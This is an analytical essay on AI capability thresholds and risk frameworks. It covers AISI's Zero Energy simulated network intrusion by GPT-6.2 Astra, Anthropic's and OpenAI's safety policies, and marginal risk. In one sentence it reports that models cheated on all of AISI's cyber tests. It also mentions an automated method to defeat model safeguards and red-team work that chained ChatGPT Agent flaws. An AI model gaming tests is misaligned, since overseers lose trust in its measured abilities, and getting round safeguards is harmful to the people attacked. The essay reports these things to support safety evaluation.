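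Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) puts the old safety levels in an appendix and gives much more space to risk reports and how outsiders review them. In legal terms, Anthropic has partly replaced a rule with something closer to a standard. A risk report can cover any relevant factor, but nobody can tell in advance which safeguards a given test result will lead to.

### The Zero Energy test

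On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published results showing that the risk a model poses depends on much more than its ability. The test, Zero Energy, is a simulated network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's authority on cyber defence, helped review the design.

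The network has strong security controls and, unlike AISI's earlier networks, no planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI gave the models nothing but the objective of gaining administrative control of the company's research systems.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
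| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

A twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra stopped early because of an unrelated infrastructure problem. The fastest successful run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed (Engadget, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*).

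The prediction had been reasonable, because no model had completed The Last Ones, an earlier simulation of a small, weakly defended network, until April. The first to do so, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at a task that AISI estimated would take human experts 20 hours.

Several conditions made Zero Energy easier than a real attack on a similar company. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against cyberattack. The network had automated protection, but no security team to notice an intruder and respond. One Windows security feature was off because it didn't work well with the simulation software, and the systems lacked the latest patches. A setup error also let the models reach protected internal systems from the start, although they still had no login details. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes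 AISI's description of this as "a position of assumed compromise".

Other conditions may have made the test harder than reality. The simulated network lacked the careless staff and forgotten old systems of a real company, and the NCSC thought it might be more secure than many live networks. A person steering the model, better supporting software or a larger budget could also have improved the results. AISI therefore treats the results as a minimum.

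GPT-6.2 Astra broke into this network in all twelve runs, which leaves little doubt that it can do so under these conditions. The 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 74% to 100%. But AISI tested only one network, so the results provide almost no information about how the success rate would vary between companies.

A capability threshold also needs a stated token budget, just as a heat limit needs a stated workload. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. If cost was proportional to tokens, the $50 run used about 22 million, and if no other run was cheaper, a cap of 20 million would have turned all twelve successes into failures. Earlier in 2026, AISI had found more generally that raising such caps changed measured capability and how fast the frontier appeared to move.

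Test scores can also be too high. In July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability tests. A model that finds a shortcut through the test software has shown some skill, though not necessarily the skill the tester wanted to measure.

### Why AISI thought the result supported "Critical"

OpenAI had already rated both Astra models Critical for cybersecurity. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI’s Astra Becomes First Model to Cross Critical Cybersecurity Threshold*, Astra was the company's first model to receive that rating. AISI judged that Zero Energy supported the rating, despite what the test left out.

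This is more consistent than it may look, because OpenAI's definition concerns ability. If AISI had left the safeguards on and the models had refused to attack, the result would have shown that the safeguards worked, but not whether the models could attack. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, a Romanian account of the results, links AISI's judgement to how the models worked. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulated networks. That closely fits the second half of the definition, which describes a new strategy against a well-defended target, given only a broad goal.

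The test doesn't perfectly match the definition, which requires an end-to-end attack, because the setup error meant the models didn't have to break into the network. A "hardened" target might also reasonably include people who respond to alarms. AISI plans to test starting positions both inside and outside the network, which should show whether the models can also break in.

Evidence that GPT-6 Astra meets the first half of the definition is weaker. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a security company's tests on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top tier, "Elite". This makes it hard to argue that GPT-6 Astra can already break into many critical systems with the strongest security. But a model only has to meet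 one half of the definition to be Critical.

### From one network to real ones

Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks without help, given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees. But he said the results did not prove that AI can reliably compromise "any hardened organization today", or show that a model could evade a capable security team.

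An invented example shows how much the missing factors can matter. Suppose a model always succeeds once it is inside an unmonitored network. An attacker gets into the network in 20% of attempts on well-defended companies and 80% of attempts on poorly defended ones. Once inside, the attack escapes detection 30% of the time at well-defended companies and 90% of the time at poorly defended ones. The model's safeguards, when on, stop nine attackers out of ten. The table gives the chance that an attempt succeeds.

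| | Well-defended company | Poorly defended company |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on | 0.6% | 7.2% |
| Safeguards off | 6% | 72% |

The highest figure is 120 times the lowest, although the model's ability is the same in all four cases.

Real safeguards are harder to summarise in one number. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each request has an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, an attacker who makes ten requests and needs only one to get through has a 59% chance of success, while one who needs all ten will almost never succeed. A break-in that takes 15 hours is probably closer to the second case, but a single trick that works on every request would remove the protection.

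Companies also limit who can use their strongest models. In May 2026 only about 40 organisations had access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and OpenAI gave models with fewer restrictions only to defenders it had vetted, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Anthropic had expected to be 6 to 18 months ahead of any rival in hacking ability, but by early May AISI had found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could also complete one of its simulated attacks. Limiting access to a model reduces the risk from that model, but reduces overall risk much less once a comparable model is available elsewhere.

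### Acting before the test is conclusive

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter safeguards, ASL-3, without having established that the model needed them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* at the time allowed the ordinary safeguards only for models "sufficiently far away" from the threshold. The company therefore had to use the stricter safeguards unless it could rule out the danger, which it couldn't do for Opus 4.

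The threshold concerned help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In one trial described in Opus 4's system card, people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had the model scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic considered a ratio of up to 2.8 acceptable and a ratio of 5 a significant additional risk. But each score had a margin of 13 percentage points, so the true ratio could easily have been above 2.8. The measured ratio also could not have reached 5, because even perfect plans would have scored only four times the internet group's average.

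A company might act on such uncertain evidence if it considers a missed danger much worse than a false alarm. Under the formula that Bilinski and colleagues used for pandemic restrictions, a company that considers a miss 99 times as bad has enough reason to act when the probability of danger is 1%.

A false alarm also had fairly minor drawbacks here, because the new filters covered only a narrow set of weapons-related requests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reports a test of an earlier version, which cut the success rate of attempts to get round the model's refusals from 86% to 4.4%. The filters also raised the model's refusal rate on ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and increased computation by 23.7%.

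OpenAI took a similar approach to hacking later that year. GPT-5 solved 27% of a set of hacking exercises in August 2025, and a newer model solved 76% in November. Because scores were rising so fast, the company began planning as though each new model could reach the High level, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). In August 2026, it said it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), this early evidence and a separate security incident added urgency to the company's work on safeguards during training.

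Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research, and either observed or expected progress can meet it. In an amended securities filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met this threshold based on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

The decision about Opus 4 concerned an existing model that Anthropic could keep testing, whereas the decision of November 2026 depended on a forecast. There is good reason to allow forecasts, because a rate of progress takes time to measure. If research has doubled in speed, a company that waits six months to be sure will have made what used to be a year's progress. As with pandemic restrictions, an early indicator leaves more time to act but is less certain.

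A company that may act on its expectations can act early, but it can also decide that it doesn't expect anything yet, and outsiders can hardly check its forecast. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had access to internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published five days before the filing. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers.

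### Risk compared with what attackers already have

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond the risk from other tools people already have. It is usually the right measure for judging a release, because withholding a model prevents only the harm that wouldn't happen without it.

Researchers have found it hard to measure how much AI models help novices with laboratory biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Participants spent up to eight weeks on laboratory tasks similar to some of the steps in making a virus. About 5% of those with AI and 7% of those without it completed the core tasks, not a meaningful difference. Across individual tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about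 1.4 times as likely, with an uncertainty range of 0.74 to 2.62.

Opus 4 had helped people much more than that in Anthropic's trial, but participants there only had to write a plan. A written test can exaggerate danger if the hard part is the hands-on work. The stricter safeguards of May 2025 may still have been justified, since the upper end of the range allows for a large effect and Anthropic couldn't have known the result at the time.

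AI may add to the risk of cyberattacks more by lowering their cost than by giving attackers new skills. The NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*, the attackers used known weaknesses, and the tools did nothing that ordinary attackers couldn't do, but the attacks were faster, more persistent and cheaper.

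A capability threshold that counts only new abilities would miss the harm a model can do by making an existing attack cheaper. If a hired expert charges $10,000 for a break-in that a model can do for $168, the attack becomes about 60 times cheaper, and companies that were too small to be worth an expert's time become worth attacking. The two levels in OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* partly allow for this. The lower level covers models that amplify existing routes to harm, and only the higher level requires a new route.

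If each company compares its model with the best one already available and accepts a 10% increase in risk, ten releases in a row will raise the risk to about 2.6 times its original level, even though each step looked harmless. OpenAI prevents this in biology by comparing its models with the tools of 2021. But a fixed baseline becomes less realistic each year. By 2030, this comparison might count help that any free model could give as added risk, and safeguards on one company's product would then do little good.

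OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its own requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without safeguards, and Anthropic's policy has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Such adjustments are reasonable if a model is judged by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what already exists, but they also mean that the least careful company can lower the standard for the rest.

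### How society's defences change the threshold

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, argued in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that the time between when a dangerous ability first appears and when almost everyone has it should serve as an "adaptation buffer". Restricting a model is useful if defenders use the extra months to adapt.

AISI has estimated how long this buffer lasts for cyberattacks. In 2026 the best models with published parameters performed about as well as restricted models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI warned that these gaps don't predict how soon models with published parameters will match the more recent jumps in ability. Haigh nevertheless expects them to reach Astra's level during 2027. Attackers who run those models themselves won't have to get past OpenAI's refusals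 or its checks on users.

Defenders can use AI as well. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, written with the NCSC, describes how AI could help defenders strengthen systems, detect and investigate attacks, and respond automatically. A commentary for RUSI, a London defence think tank, suggests that if both sides have comparable tools, the advantage will shift to what people can still add, such as niche skills or insider access.

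But the NCSC considers it almost certain that some systems will keep up with AI-enabled threats while a large proportion will be more vulnerable. Haigh now advises organisations to fix weaknesses within hours. If the buffer lasts seven months, an organisation that needs a year to replace an old system will be exposed for at least five months.

Defences against cyberattacks are only partly comparable to immunity. During the pandemic, vaccinating half of a population also partly protected the other half, because the virus reached fewer of them. But when half of all companies improve their defences, attackers can turn to the rest, and cheap automated attempts make those companies easier to find. Average defences are therefore a poor basis for adjusting a capability threshold. A regulator would need to know how many poorly defended hospitals, councils and power companies remain.

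### How far to trust the context

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) gives one of the better arguments for looking beyond the model. A model that writes a persuasive email usually has no information about whether the email is for marketing or fraud. An email provider can see where a message comes from and how many people receive it, so it is better placed to stop the fraud. A capability threshold for writing persuasive emails would apply to almost every chatbot but protect few people.

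This argument is less convincing for rare and very destructive attacks, where one failure may be enough. It also assumes that the other protections work. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated way to defeat the safeguards of even the best-protected models. In October it found that removing dangerous material from the training data of openly published protein models was effective, but that further training might undo the effect.

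Careful testers can also be too optimistic at first. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US government's AI testing centre found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use a computer for its user. The testers initially thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws harmless. After further work, they combined the two flaws into an attack that succeeded about half the time.

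Theft is a more serious problem, because it can remove several protections at once. A company might argue that its model is safe because only 40 organisations can use it, every request passes through a filter and staff watch for misuse. If someone stole the parameters, none of these protections would apply. In the invented example of the two networks, the risk would move from the top row of the table to the bottom one, and the company could not reverse this.

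The company also has a conflict of interest, because it judges its own context and loses money if it delays a release. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the framework leaves very unclear how much assurance would be enough for safeguards against misuse. It considers models that companies keep on their own servers less worrying, because a company can withdraw one if people clearly misuse it. Outside review would help with the conflict of interest. Since April 2026, Anthropic's policy has allowed the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, to request an external review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers.

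A company could also let context affect some duties and not others. Vetted users and working filters are good reasons to release a model that would be too dangerous to publish openly, but they don't justify weaker protection against theft, because a thief bypasses both. OpenAI already follows this logic in requiring safeguards during the development of a Critical model, whatever the plans for its release. Reaching the capability threshold should still be enough to trigger security requirements, even if the decision about release depends on much more.
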